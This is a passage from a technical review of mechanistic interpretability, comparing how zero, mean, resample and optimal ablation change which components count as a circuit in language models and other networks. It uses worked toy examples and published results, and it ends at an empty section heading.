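To find a circuit, researchers usually score each component by how much damage ablating it does and keep those with the highest scores. The replacement value changes the scores, so it can change which components they keep. In the toy network, for example, a researcher might keep every component whose ablation gives an average squared error above 0.4.

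| Replacement | Error with A ablated | Error with B ablated | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 4.25 | 0.25 | A |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | Empty |
| Resample | 0.5 | 0.5 | A and B |

A and B carry the same signal, yet each method produces a different circuit.

Scores, rankings and circuit membership can change separately. Switching from mean to resample ablation doubles the scores of A and B but leaves them tied, so a researcher who also doubled the threshold from 0.2 to 0.4 would keep both components under either method. Zero ablation also changes the ranking, so any threshold between 0.25 and 4.25 keeps A and drops B. Some researchers instead keep a fixed share of components, such as the top 10%, so membership depends only on the ranking. Experiments on real networks often measure only scores or only rankings, which doesn't directly show how much membership would change.

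### Six choices that define an ablation

The first systematic demonstration that a circuit's score depends on the ablation method came from Miller and colleagues in 2024. Zhang and Nanda had compared a smaller set of methods the year before. Miller and colleagues describe an ablation by six choices:

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLP blocks, neurons, or learned features |
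| What to replace | A component's whole output, a single connection, or a complete path from input to output |
| Replacement value | Zero, a mean, an activation from another input, or an activation from a run with added noise |
| Token positions | All of them, or only particular ones |
| Direction | Noising or denoising |
| Which set to ablate | The circuit or its complement |

They then compared seven studies from 2020 to 2023. Six examined particular behaviours, such as factual recall and the indirect object task, and the seventh introduced a program that discovers circuits automatically. No two used the same method, and the methods differed in more than the replacement value. Wang and colleagues used mean activations, while the other six took activations from another run, three by noising and three by denoising.

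### One circuit, many scores

Miller and colleagues re-tested the indirect object circuit, which had a published score of 87%. They kept the circuit the same and changed one or more testing choices at a time.

| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace single connections instead of whole head outputs | Substantially higher |
| Resample from ABC prompts instead of using their mean | Lower |
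| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Lower |
| Average over more ABC prompts | Higher |
| Test on BABA prompts instead of ABBA prompts | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

Scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as a set of connections at particular token positions, and the test that most closely fits this description gave a median score well over 100%. Miller and colleagues point out that such scores would have made Wang and colleagues less confident in the circuit and might have led them to include different connections.

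The last row of the table involves no change to the network. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 1 and 5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 2 and 3. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the circuit recovers 83% of the full model's average logit difference. But it recovers 200% on the first prompt and 60% on the second, which average to 130%.

Scores also varied from prompt to prompt under a single method. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit matches the model on average but fails to match it on many individual prompts.

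Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that the extreme scores are largely harmless. Their measure is slightly different, but it is also a ratio, so it becomes huge when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model has a logit difference of 0.01 and the circuit has 2.01, the circuit scores 20,100%. If the full model has 4 and the circuit has 2, it scores 50%. The circuit is off by 2 in both cases. This explains the outliers, and perhaps some of the ordinary spread. But losing half of a logit difference of 4 is a substantial failure, so researchers still need to check individual prompts.

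Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two other circuits, one of which completes Python documentation in a small attention-only transformer. The circuit's discoverers had tested it by resampling whole head outputs. When Miller and colleagues instead replaced single connections, the circuit performed much better with mean activations than with resampled ones. If the discoverers had tested connections, they could have been more or less confident in the circuit depending on which replacement they used.

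A circuit in Pythia-2.8B helps the model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Guessing at random gives 33% accuracy, and mean-ablating the whole model gives about the same. Resample-ablating the whole model gives 0%, because the replacement always comes from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, so the model answers with the wrong sport. The circuit also scored 0% when Miller and colleagues resample-ablated everything outside it, but it scored much higher when they used mean ablation. They note that the original research aimed to find where recall happens, not to isolate a complete circuit, so the 0% does not refute its claim.

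### A network with a known program

A low score for a circuit in GPT-2 could mean that the circuit is wrong or that the test is unsuitable. To distinguish these possibilities, Miller and colleagues used networks that Tracr had compiled from known algorithms.

One of these networks reads a string of letters and outputs the proportion of letters so far that are x at each position. For the string y, x, z, x, w, the outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The first MLP block marks each x, and a head in the second layer averages the marks over the current and earlier positions. The other head and the other MLP block do nothing.

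The second-layer head also receives a direct connection from the input embeddings. It uses this connection only to find out the position of each letter, so that it averages over the right ones. Whether the connection belongs to the circuit depends on the replacement:

- Zero ablation destroys the positional information. The head can no longer pick out the earlier letters, so the connection must be in the circuit.
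- Resample ablation inserts the embeddings of another string. These contain different letters but the same positions, so the output does not change and the connection can be left out.

Mean ablation at each position would preserve the positions too, so it would agree with resampling here.

This difference had affected an earlier comparison of three discovery algorithms by Arthur Conmy and colleagues. The algorithms work as follows:

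- ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, ablating connections one at a time and keeping those that matter.
- Subnetwork probing trains a mask that switches off as many components as possible while keeping the output close to the original.
- Head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each component.

All three algorithms use resample ablation or an approximation of it, but Conmy and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to miss part of the correct circuit. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the connections needed under resample ablation, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. They got the same result on a second compiled network, which reverses a sequence.

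Subnetwork probing and head importance scoring originally scored whole components, and the earlier comparison counted a connection as important if it joined two important components. That rule fails when both components matter but the connection between them doesn't, so Miller and colleagues also modified the two algorithms to score connections directly. The perfect results therefore depend on matching what the algorithms replace as well as the value they insert. As with other tests on Tracr networks, success here is weak evidence about trained models.

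### Does the ablation define the task?

Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation. In their words, "The ablation partly determines the task." In the compiled network, the researcher has to decide whether working out the positions is part of the task. If it is, zero ablation gives the correct circuit; otherwise, resampling does.

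Someone could reply that a network has only one mechanism, so at least one of the circuits must be wrong. The compiled network seems to support this. Its head can't compute the proportion without the positions, so the connection that supplies them is part of how the program works. On this view, zero ablation finds the right circuit and resample ablation misses a necessary connection.

But the same reasoning doesn't make zero ablation a reliable guide to the mechanism. Removing both A's constant in the toy network and the later subtraction that cancels it would leave every answer unchanged. Zero ablation still gives A's constant a large effect, as it does the positional information that the compiled network uses to compute its answers.

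The resampling result also doesn't seem wrong about the compiled network. It correctly shows that the connection carries nothing useful about which letters are in the string, and the zero-ablation result correctly shows that the head needs something from the connection. The zero-ablation circuit covers everything the network needs to compute a proportion, while the resampling circuit covers how the letters determine it. Miller and colleagues seem to be right on this example.

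Their conclusion works less well when two replacements delete the same information. In the indirect object task, the mean over ABC prompts and a resampled activation from an ABC prompt both remove the original names and keep the sentence template. The circuit's task is therefore almost the same under both methods, yet resampling whole head outputs gave systematically lower scores. If the layers were linear, both methods would give the same average, so the gap probably comes from a nonlinear response to the inserted names. The athlete example is clearer. Both replacements remove the athlete's identity, and the whole drop from 33% to 0% for the fully ablated model comes from the wrong sport that resampling inserts.

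Other results look like artefacts however the task is described. In the toy network with the silent unit, mean-ablating A produced an error of 9.25, almost all of it from that unit. A threshold of 1 would therefore include A in the circuit and exclude B, even though the silent unit plays no part in computing the network's answers on natural inputs.

When two replacement values give different circuits, the interpretation depends on what information each one deletes. If one deletes positions and letters while the other deletes only letters, both circuits can be correct. If both delete the same information, at least one of the circuits reflects the inserted value.

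The measure of behaviour also has to fit the question. Miller and colleagues suggest zero ablation for researchers who want the indirect object circuit to include the components that make the model predict a name, and mean ablation for those who take that prediction as given. But a head that only raises every name's logit equally does not change the logit difference between two names, so a researcher who scores components by logit difference would exclude it under either replacement. Including it would also require a measure that compares names with other words.

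### Zero and mean ablation in newer models

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of science questions.

The circuits came from two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients) and RelP (relevance patching). Both estimate how much the output would change if a component's activation were swapped between a prompt and an altered version of it. The study kept the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. It then ablated each circuit twice, first by setting the components' activations to zero, then by replacing them with their averages over altered prompts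 from the task under test.

The table gives average results. Necessity, as before, compares the damage from ablating the circuit with the damage from ablating a random set of the same size. The specificity gap is how many more percentage points of accuracy a task loses from ablating its own circuit than from ablating another task's circuit.

| Circuit | Necessity, zero | Necessity, mean | Specificity gap, zero | Specificity gap, mean |
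|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 0.49 | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 0.50 | 0.45 | 26.8 | 30.7 |

The study concludes that its findings hold under mean ablation, and the averages support this. In both specificity columns, circuits of neurons are specific to their tasks, while circuits of heads and MLP blocks are not. Accuracy losses under the two replacements also correlated at 0.97 for circuits of heads and MLP blocks, across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit. For circuits of neurons, the correlation was 0.86 with EAP-IG and 0.80 with RelP. Agreement was weakest for the RelP neuron circuits in the two Llama models, where necessity fell from 0.48 and 0.49 under zero ablation to 0.39 and 0.36 under mean ablation.

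However, the study compared only scores. It used the same circuits throughout, so switching from zero to mean ablation couldn't add or remove a component. Separate searches with zero and mean ablation might have selected quite different components.

High correlations between scores may also be easier to get with large circuits. In the base Gemma 2 model, the top 10% of components for an example included on average 20 to 24 of the 26 MLP blocks. Replacing most of a model's MLP blocks with constants will probably ruin its answers whatever the constants are. The result is therefore less informative about ablating one or two heads, where the replacement value can matter more.

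The two discovery methods disagreed much more than the two ablations did. Overlap between circuits was measured with the Jaccard index, the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of ten heads that share four heads have an index of 4/16, or 0.25. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average index of only 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an index of 0.56. Both methods estimate the effect of replacing activations with those from an altered prompt, so researchers who agree on the type of replacement can still find very different components.

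### Every connection in a fruit-fly model

In a smaller network, a researcher can repeat the whole search with each type of replacement value. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) did this in a model of the fruit fly's visual system, which is wired according to a map of the fly's neurons and trained to estimate motion in video. The model groups the connections between neurons into 604 classes, one for each pair of connected cell types.

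Dhawan ablated each of the 604 connections separately in ten trained versions of the model and measured the effect on two behaviours: the response to a moving striped pattern, and a reversed response to a pattern whose light and dark stripes swap. He mainly replaced the current that a connection carries with zero, its average over films of motion in other directions, or its value in the film for the other behaviour.

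For each replacement, Dhawan listed the 20 connections with the largest effects. On average, only 6.6 connections appeared in all three lists for the first behaviour and 5.3 for the second. This "stable core" is far larger than the roughly 0.02 connections that three random lists of 20 would share, but it makes up only a quarter to a third of each list. Dhawan ran every ablation three times and got the same top 20 each time, so measurement noise does not explain the differences.

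The top 20 connections also changed when Dhawan replaced each connection's current with its average over the film he was testing the model on. On average, the new top 20 shared about 16 connections with the top 20 found using averages over the other films. The test film's average is a poor replacement because it still carries information about that film, such as the direction of motion.

This leak made the circuits found much smaller. Dhawan searched for sets of connections that could reproduce the model's output on at least six of eight films with all other connections ablated. With zeros as replacement values, adding connections one at a time never succeeded within 60 connections in any of the ten models, and choosing the connections with the largest individual effects took a median of 320. With averages over the test film, a median of 4.5 connections was enough in 16 of 20 cases. Only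 3 of those 16 circuits contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the model's output. The other 13 could not carry information from the film to the output, so that information must have come from the replacement values.

Dhawan also tested edge attribution patching, a fast method that uses gradients to estimate the effect of ablating each connection. He computed the estimates for one replacement and compared them with the measured effects for the same or a different replacement.

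| Replacement in the estimate | Replacement in the measurement | Rank correlation, first behaviour | Rank correlation, second behaviour | AUROC for the top 20 | Connections from the top 20 that it found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.927 | 10.0 |
| Zero | Average over other films | 0.19 | 0.06 | 0.933 | 9.7 |
| Average over other films | Average over other films | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.970 | 13.1 |
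| Zero | Current from the other behaviour | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.943 | 9.6 |
| Current from the other behaviour | Current from the other behaviour | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.961 | 11.4 |

When the replacements don't match, the ranking of all 604 connections is almost entirely lost, but the AUROC stays above 0.93. Dhawan concludes that the method can identify the important connections under any of these replacements, although its effect sizes are meaningful only for the replacement it was built for.

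The AUROC is a lenient measure of membership, though. With 584 connections outside the top 20, an AUROC of 0.933 means that on average about 39 of them score higher than a given top-20 connection. This is why the mismatched estimate found only about half of the top 20. A researcher could still use the estimate to choose candidates to test individually, but treating its top 20 as the circuit would get about half of the connections wrong.

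These results come from one unusual network, and a transformer's residual stream might make the lists agree either more or less. They are still the most direct evidence here about which components belong to a circuit, because Dhawan repeated the selection of components as well as the test.

### Other reasons for circuits to change

Changing the prompts can also change the circuit, even when the replacement method stays the same. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group but shared almost nothing across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the indirect object and later-year tasks, and in Pythia-160M.

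Averaging over templates can hide differences in a head's effect between them. Suppose a head has an effect of 0.8 on prompts from one template and 0 on prompts from another. If the two templates are equally common, its average effect is 0.4, which is exactly the threshold in the toy example. Adding a few prompts from the first template would put the head in the circuit, while adding a few from the second would take the same head out.

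The approximations that fast discovery methods use are another source of instability. EAP-IG moves the input in steps from the altered prompt to the original one, averages the gradient over the steps, and multiplies this average by the total change in the activation. Wu and colleagues prove that EAP-IG can rank components in the wrong order. For example, suppose an activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradient is 1 in the first step and 0 in the second. The true effect is 4, but EAP-IG computes 4 × ½ = 2, so it would rank this activation below one with a true effect of 3 and a constant gradient. Wu and colleagues' alternative multiplies each step's gradient by the change in the activation during that step, which gives 4. Circuits found with this method were at least about as stable as EAP-IG circuits when they drew new samples of prompts from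 the same templates.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured how much the circuits found in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B changed when they repeated the search on 100 resampled datasets, reworded the prompts, or changed the method's settings, including whether the replacement was a mean or an activation from an altered prompt. Even without approximation, the effect of ablating the same connection varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Approximations added more noise, and the final selection step turned small differences in scores into large differences in which connections were included.

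Varying several settings at once on the later-year task produced many different circuits in GPT-2 small, and no method consistently gave similar ones. That comparison doesn't show how much of the variety is due to the replacement value, but it suggests that a researcher who compares one zero-ablation circuit with one mean-ablation circuit could mistake sampling noise for an effect of the replacement. Repeating each search on resampled prompts would show how much the circuits differ when the replacement stays the same.

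### When several circuits pass the same test

More than one circuit may pass the same test, even when the network, inputs and replacement value are fixed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They ran each circuit as a separate network, which amounts to zeroing everything outside it, and 85 gave the right answer every time.

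There are probably fewer than 85 distinct mechanisms, because adding a harmless neuron to a working circuit can produce another working circuit. Preferring smaller circuits would remove such duplicates, but Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments. The ambiguity remained in a larger network that they trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, the only ones they could search, contained 3,209 valid circuits.

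Méloux and colleagues discuss whether it matters that several circuits can explain the same behaviour. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour may be satisfied with any circuit that works. Someone who claims to have found the mechanism needs a further reason to prefer one circuit over the others. Testing each circuit with different replacement values could provide one, since a circuit that works only when the outputs of all other components are set to zero is less convincing than one that also works with means and resampled activations. But several circuits might pass all three tests.

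Two circuits with little overlap aren't necessarily rival explanations. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, the neuron circuits from EAP-IG and RelP overlapped by only 0.16, yet zeroing either did about the same damage on average. This shows that the model does worse without either circuit, but not that either can do the task alone, so the two may be different parts of a larger mechanism. Each of the 85 XOR circuits, by contrast, can do the task alone, so any one of them could be the explanation.

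## Optimal ablation and other proposals for choosing a value

Zero, mean and resample ablation all choose the replacement value by a fixed rule, regardless of how much damage the value does. Li and Janson propose searching for the value that does the least damage. Other proposals keep the usual values and add a check, such as a control experiment or a second ablation method.

### The constant that does the least damage

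Optimal ablation replaces a component's activation with a single constant, the same on every prompt:

ã* = the constant ã that minimises the average of L(M(x | do(a = ã)), M(x)) over prompts x

L measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the full model's. Li and Janson use KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. They compare against the full model's predictions because they want to explain what the model does, including its mistakes. Suppose a component only adds noise that changes some answers without making them worse on average. It would have no importance if L compared predictions with the right answers, but it has some under their measure.

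There is no formula for ã*, so they start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent.

To prove that no input-independent replacement does better, let g(r) be the average loss over prompts when every prompt gets the replacement r.

1. Suppose a method draws r at random without regard to the prompt. The average loss for a given draw is then g(r).
2. The method's overall loss is the average of g(r) over all draws.
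3. The optimal constant gives the smallest value of g, and an average can't be lower than the smallest value in it.

Zero and mean ablation are special cases in which the replacement r is the same for every prompt. Paired resampling can beat the optimal constant because its replacement depends on the prompt.

Every replacement that doesn't depend on the input deletes the same information, so Li and Janson attribute any loss above that of the optimal constant to information the worse value inserted. They acknowledge that the optimal constant may also insert information, since any value may carry some to the later layers.

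### Results in GPT-2

Li and Janson compared the methods on the attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the indirect object task.

| Method | Rank correlation with paired resampling | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Independent resampling | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean over prompts with unrelated names | 0.833 | 31.7% |
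| Optimal | 0.907 | 100% |
| Paired resampling | 1 | 88.9% |

Of the ablation methods compared, optimal ablation ranks components most similarly to paired resampling, and it doesn't need altered prompts. For the median component, it also hurt the model's performance slightly less than paired resampling did, although it deletes at least as much information.

The high correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods ignore constant contributions. If a head adds the same vector on every prompt, the optimal constant is that vector and the loss is 0. Optimal ablation, like paired resampling, would therefore miss the head even if the model needed that vector.

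To find circuits, Li and Janson trained a mask that selects which connections to keep. At the same time, they trained one constant per component, which replaces the value on all of its ablated connections. With 1,000 connections kept, the best circuit for the indirect object task under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best one under paired resampling, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under independent resampling.

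They also compared the circuits from these searches with those researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-made one had only 29% lower loss on the indirect object task and 42% lower loss on the later-year task. Under the other methods, circuits smaller than the hand-made ones had 84% to 85% lower loss on the first task and 70% to 84% lower loss on the second. Li and Janson conclude that the hand-made circuits were close to optimal, and that the values the other methods inserted had made them look bad.

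That is plausible, but the comparison favours optimal ablation in another way. A constant for one head in GPT-2 small has 768 numbers, and the search fits such a vector for every component it ablates. Although these vectors can't depend on the prompt, they can carry information about the task, such as the fact that a name comes next. A small circuit may therefore look sufficient partly because of the constants.

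Li and Janson also used the method in place of noise in the factual-recall experiments of Meng and colleagues. They replaced the embeddings of the subject's name with one trained constant, then restored original activations in GPT-2 XL. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 of 48 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. Around layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The constant therefore separates important layers from unimportant ones more sharply than noise does.

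### The toy network again

In the toy network, the answer is ((A − 4) + B) ÷ 2. Without any extra unit, A's best constant is its mean of 4, with an error of 0.25. With the silent unit, which adds 3 × max(0, 1 − |A − 4|), the average squared error from setting A to a constant a is

0.25 + ((a − 4)/2 + the silent unit's output)²

The first term is the error caused by losing A's signal. The second is 0 only at a = 22/7, where the silent unit exactly cancels the shift in the answer.

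| A set to | Does A ever output this? | Silent unit adds | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0 | 4.25 |
| 3 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |
| 22/7 (about 3.14) | No | 3/7 | 0.25 |
| 4 (the mean) | No | 3 | 9.25 |
| 5 | Yes | 0 | 0.5 |

Setting A to 22/7 puts it below its mean, which makes the answer 3/7 too low, and the silent unit adds 3/7 back. This optimal constant gives the right measure of A's signal, 0.25, but it partly activates a unit that is never active on natural inputs. The lowest loss therefore doesn't guarantee a natural state. A researcher studying how the later layers behave without A's signal would see activity from a unit that is normally silent.

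Gradient descent may also miss the best value. The error falls in both directions from the mean of 4. A search that moves down reaches the best value, 22/7, but one that moves up stops at 5, where the error is twice as large.

The result is more troublesome with the other extra unit, which adds 3 × max(0, 1 − |A − 4 + B|). The best constant for A is 2.44. When s is +1, the unit adds 1.32 and the answer is 1.04. When s is −1, the unit stays off and the answer is −1.28. The average squared error is 0.04, far below the 0.25 that losing A's signal would otherwise cause. Because the unit also depends on B, which still carries s, the constant makes a normally inactive unit substitute for A.

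Li and Janson ask how well the model could have done without the component, and for this network 0.04 is the correct answer. But 0.04 is far too low as a measure of how much A contributes on natural inputs.

Optimal ablation searches for its replacement value, so it may find hidden pathways, as the trained interventions that Liu and Chen tested often did. Their experiments didn't include optimal ablation, so we don't know how often its constants work through such pathways in real models. Clamping later neurons to their natural ranges would catch both toy examples.

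### Optimal ablation and Woodward's conditions

If X is a component's whole output, optimal ablation meets all four of Woodward's conditions, for the same reasons as zero ablation.

A researcher who chooses the value by looking at the outcome still measures a real effect of that value, just as a doctor who tries many doses of a drug and reports the one with the fewest side effects has measured a real effect of that dose. The estimate may be biased, though, because a constant fitted to a few prompts may do worse on new ones. Testing on different prompts solves this. In the factual-recall experiments, Li and Janson trained the constant on 60% of the data and tested it on the rest.

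Comparing components is less straightforward, because Woodward defines an effect by two values of X and optimal ablation picks the second value separately for each component. When a researcher ablates a circuit's complement, the constants also depend on the circuit. Two circuits' scores therefore come from different interventions, each chosen to raise the loss as little as possible for that circuit.

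Optimal ablation still requires choosing a reference distribution. If the repeated name comes first in every prompt, one constant can supply the S-Inhibition Heads' position signal, just as the mean over those prompts would. If the distribution is a single prompt, the optimal constant is the component's own activation, so every component scores 0.

### A benchmark test

In *MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested optimal ablation as a tool for finding circuits. They trained a constant for each component, then used edge attribution patching to estimate the effect of replacing each connection's value with that constant. They also estimated these effects for mean ablation and paired resampling. For each method, they kept the highest-scoring connections and measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes.

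Their main score is the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 across sizes, so 0 is best.

| Task and model | Mean | Paired resampling | Optimal | Random circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| Indirect object, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.73 |

Paired resampling scored best in every comparison, and Mueller and colleagues describe the mean and optimal scores as similar. They expected paired resampling to do best because they tested every circuit with it, whichever method had found the circuit. The table shows that optimal constants are a poor way to find circuits that must pass a paired-resampling test, but not that the circuits are wrong. This fits the advice of Miller and colleagues to match the ablation to the task.

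They had trained one of their models to solve the indirect object task in a particular way, so its circuit was known and they could check directly whether each method ranked the true connections above the others. The AUROC was 0.78 for mean ablation, 0.77 for optimal ablation and 0.73 for paired resampling. The advantage of paired resampling therefore disappeared when the test didn't itself use paired resampling, though the difference was small and this was only one model.

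The benchmark also used optimal ablation differently from the method's inventors. To save compute, Mueller and colleagues trained the constants beforehand instead of together with the circuit. They report that optimal ablation takes too long to run on larger models, and give no results for it on Gemma-2 2B or Llama-3.1 8B.

### Moving edited activations back towards natural ones

Another proposal is to edit the activation first and then make the result more natural. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on a language model's activations. Diffusion models learn to turn random noise into realistic examples, and image researchers already use them to make unrealistic pictures realistic while keeping their content. The paper does the same for steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to an activation to change the language model's behaviour.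 A diffusion model can learn a curved or clustered set of activations, which a straight line or flat subspace can't capture.

This method could help with mean ablation. The average of the seven days on the circle is at the centre, and a good model of the activations would move it onto the circle. However, the paper applies the method to steering, so its effect on ablation is an inference.

However, moving a state back towards natural ones may also restore what the researcher deleted. Suppose the researcher mean-ablates A in the toy network when s is +1, which gives A = 4 and B = +1. The natural pairs are (5, +1) and (3, −1), and the nearer one is (5, +1). A model that has learned both components together would set A back to 5, so the ablation would have no effect. A model that has learned A alone would have to pick between 3 and 5, which are equally close to 4, without access to s. This amounts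 to independent resampling.

Some researchers who remove features from a network's input draw replacements that fit the remaining features. Li and Janson argue that, inside a network, the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's activation almost exactly. Nearly any change to one neuron alone is then off-distribution, and a replacement that fully fit the others would just be the original value. They prefer to ask whether a replacement gives later layers misleading information, which even an ordinary activation from another prompt can do.

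Moving a whole residual-stream vector back may also change parts of it that the researcher wanted to leave alone, which would make the edit fail Woodward's single-route condition. Liu and Chen point out that this approach evaluates an activation only where the edit is made. In their experiments, distance measured there couldn't identify which successes came through the wrong mechanism.

### Comparing an ablation with a random change of the same size

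An ablation may do damage only because it moves the residual stream a long way at a sensitive point. Kousar and Zia (2026) built a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that use both attention blocks and Mamba blocks. Mamba blocks read an image's patches in sequence while updating a running state.

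Mean ablation of a block changes its output by Δ = mean − output. The control has three steps:

1. Compute Δ for the image, as in an ordinary mean ablation.
2. Shuffle the entries of Δ, using the same shuffle for every image. The shuffled vector has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed.
3. Add the shuffled vector to the block's original output and measure accuracy.

If the output is (3, 1) and the mean is (1, 2), then Δ is (−2, 1). Mean ablation gives (1, 2), while the control shuffles Δ to (1, −2) and adds that to the output, giving (4, −1). Kousar and Zia call the difference in damage between the two the content effect. They averaged the control over ten shuffles and repeated it with random sign flips instead of shuffles.

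Mean ablation and the control did nearly equal damage in the smallest MambaVision model, tested on 50,000 images. Mean-ablating the most important block by this measure lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points, and the control lowered it by 1.29. The content effect averaged −0.016 points over all 12 blocks, and only one block did significantly more damage when ablated than its control did. Ranking this model's blocks by ablation damage therefore mostly shows how sensitive the network is at each point.

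Comparing ablation with the control can detect an effect of content. In two image classifiers without Mamba blocks, ablation did up to 4.2 and 1.0 points more damage than the control. But single blocks also matter more in those models, and as a share of total damage, the content effect in the small MambaVision model was similar to that in one of them.

Resampling didn't change the ranking of blocks much, but it did significantly more damage than mean ablation in seven of the 12 blocks. Kousar and Zia attribute the extra damage to the size of the change, since a resampled output differs from the original by about √2 times as much as the mean does. That matches the doubled squared error in the toy network.

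Ablating all six attention blocks together, however, caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the separate losses. The loss was only 7.8 points in a control that used the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network. The blocks' content matters a lot, but much of it is shared between blocks, so ablating one block at a time understates its importance.

The toy network shows the control's limits. Mean-ablating A changes it by −s. A is a single number, so there is nothing to shuffle, but the sign-flip version of the control adds +s instead, which sets A to 4 + 2s and the answer to 1.5s. The squared error is 0.25, the same as under mean ablation, so the content effect is 0 even though A carries half of the signal. With the silent unit, mean ablation gives an error of 9.25 while the control still gives 0.25, so the silent unit's contribution would count as content.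 As Kousar and Zia acknowledge, a content effect shows only that the direction of a change matters. The cause may be a hidden pathway.

Shuffling can also create unnatural states by putting large values where small ones belong. In the first layer of one comparison model, the shuffled control reduced performance by 10.1 points, while the real ablation reduced it by only 1.4. Using a single shuffle can also give misleading results. In another comparison model, one block's content effect fell from 1.65 points with one shuffle to 0.32 with ten.

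The choice of reference distribution also matters here. When Kousar and Zia enlarged the images, the average content effect was 0.23 points with means computed on the larger images and about 0 with means computed on the original size. The mismatched means added an unnatural offset to both the ablation and its control, which hid the difference between them.

Removing random parts of the network is a simpler control, but it matches the ablation less closely. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), cutting all of a circuit's connections left accuracy on the indirect object task at 0.52, while cutting the same number of random connections left it at 0.98. The random cut matches the number of connections but not the size or location of the change, so the result can't show whether accuracy fell because of the information removed or because the network is more sensitive to changes of that size or in that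 location.

### Agreement across several methods

Researchers can also repeat an experiment with different replacement values. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that see examples of addition in which every answer is one too high and then continue the pattern. Ablating a set of heads reduced accuracy on the off-by-one answers to 0% and raised accuracy on the ordinary answers to 100%, whether the replacement was zero, a mean over 100 ordinary additions, or a value chosen for each prompt.

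This is good evidence because all three methods produced the same specific change in behaviour. A disrupted model could easily have given other wrong answers under one of them, but it gave the ordinary sum under all three. Agreement is less informative when the methods only lower accuracy, since different replacements can break a model in different ways.

Disagreement between ablation methods can show that a finding depends on the inserted value. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits had a small advantage on the band (subset) of inputs they came from. This advantage was statistically significant in every model under resample ablation but in none under mean ablation. Under zero ablation it vanished, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations and not from real specialisation.

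That conclusion is reasonable, but the other two tests were weak. Accuracy nearly collapsed under zero ablation in the larger models, so one circuit could hardly beat another. Under mean ablation, the shared core of the circuits had almost no accuracy in those models, so the paper measured any advantage from a baseline near zero.

Requiring agreement between ablation methods can also reject good circuits. *Circuit Condensation* found and tested its circuits with paired resampling. Under mean ablation, a circuit for completing documentation scored 0.92 in one model, while circuits for the same task in two other models scored 0.00. The paper therefore limits its claim, noting that a circuit's size under paired resampling doesn't show whether the circuit works with all other activity set to zero. The methods delete different information, so a circuit that passes under one method and fails under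 another may be right for one task and incomplete for another.

Agreement between ablation methods helps least when they share a flaw. Mean, resample and optimal ablation all preserve constants, so a component that supplies only a constant would score near 0 under all three.

### Statistical guarantees

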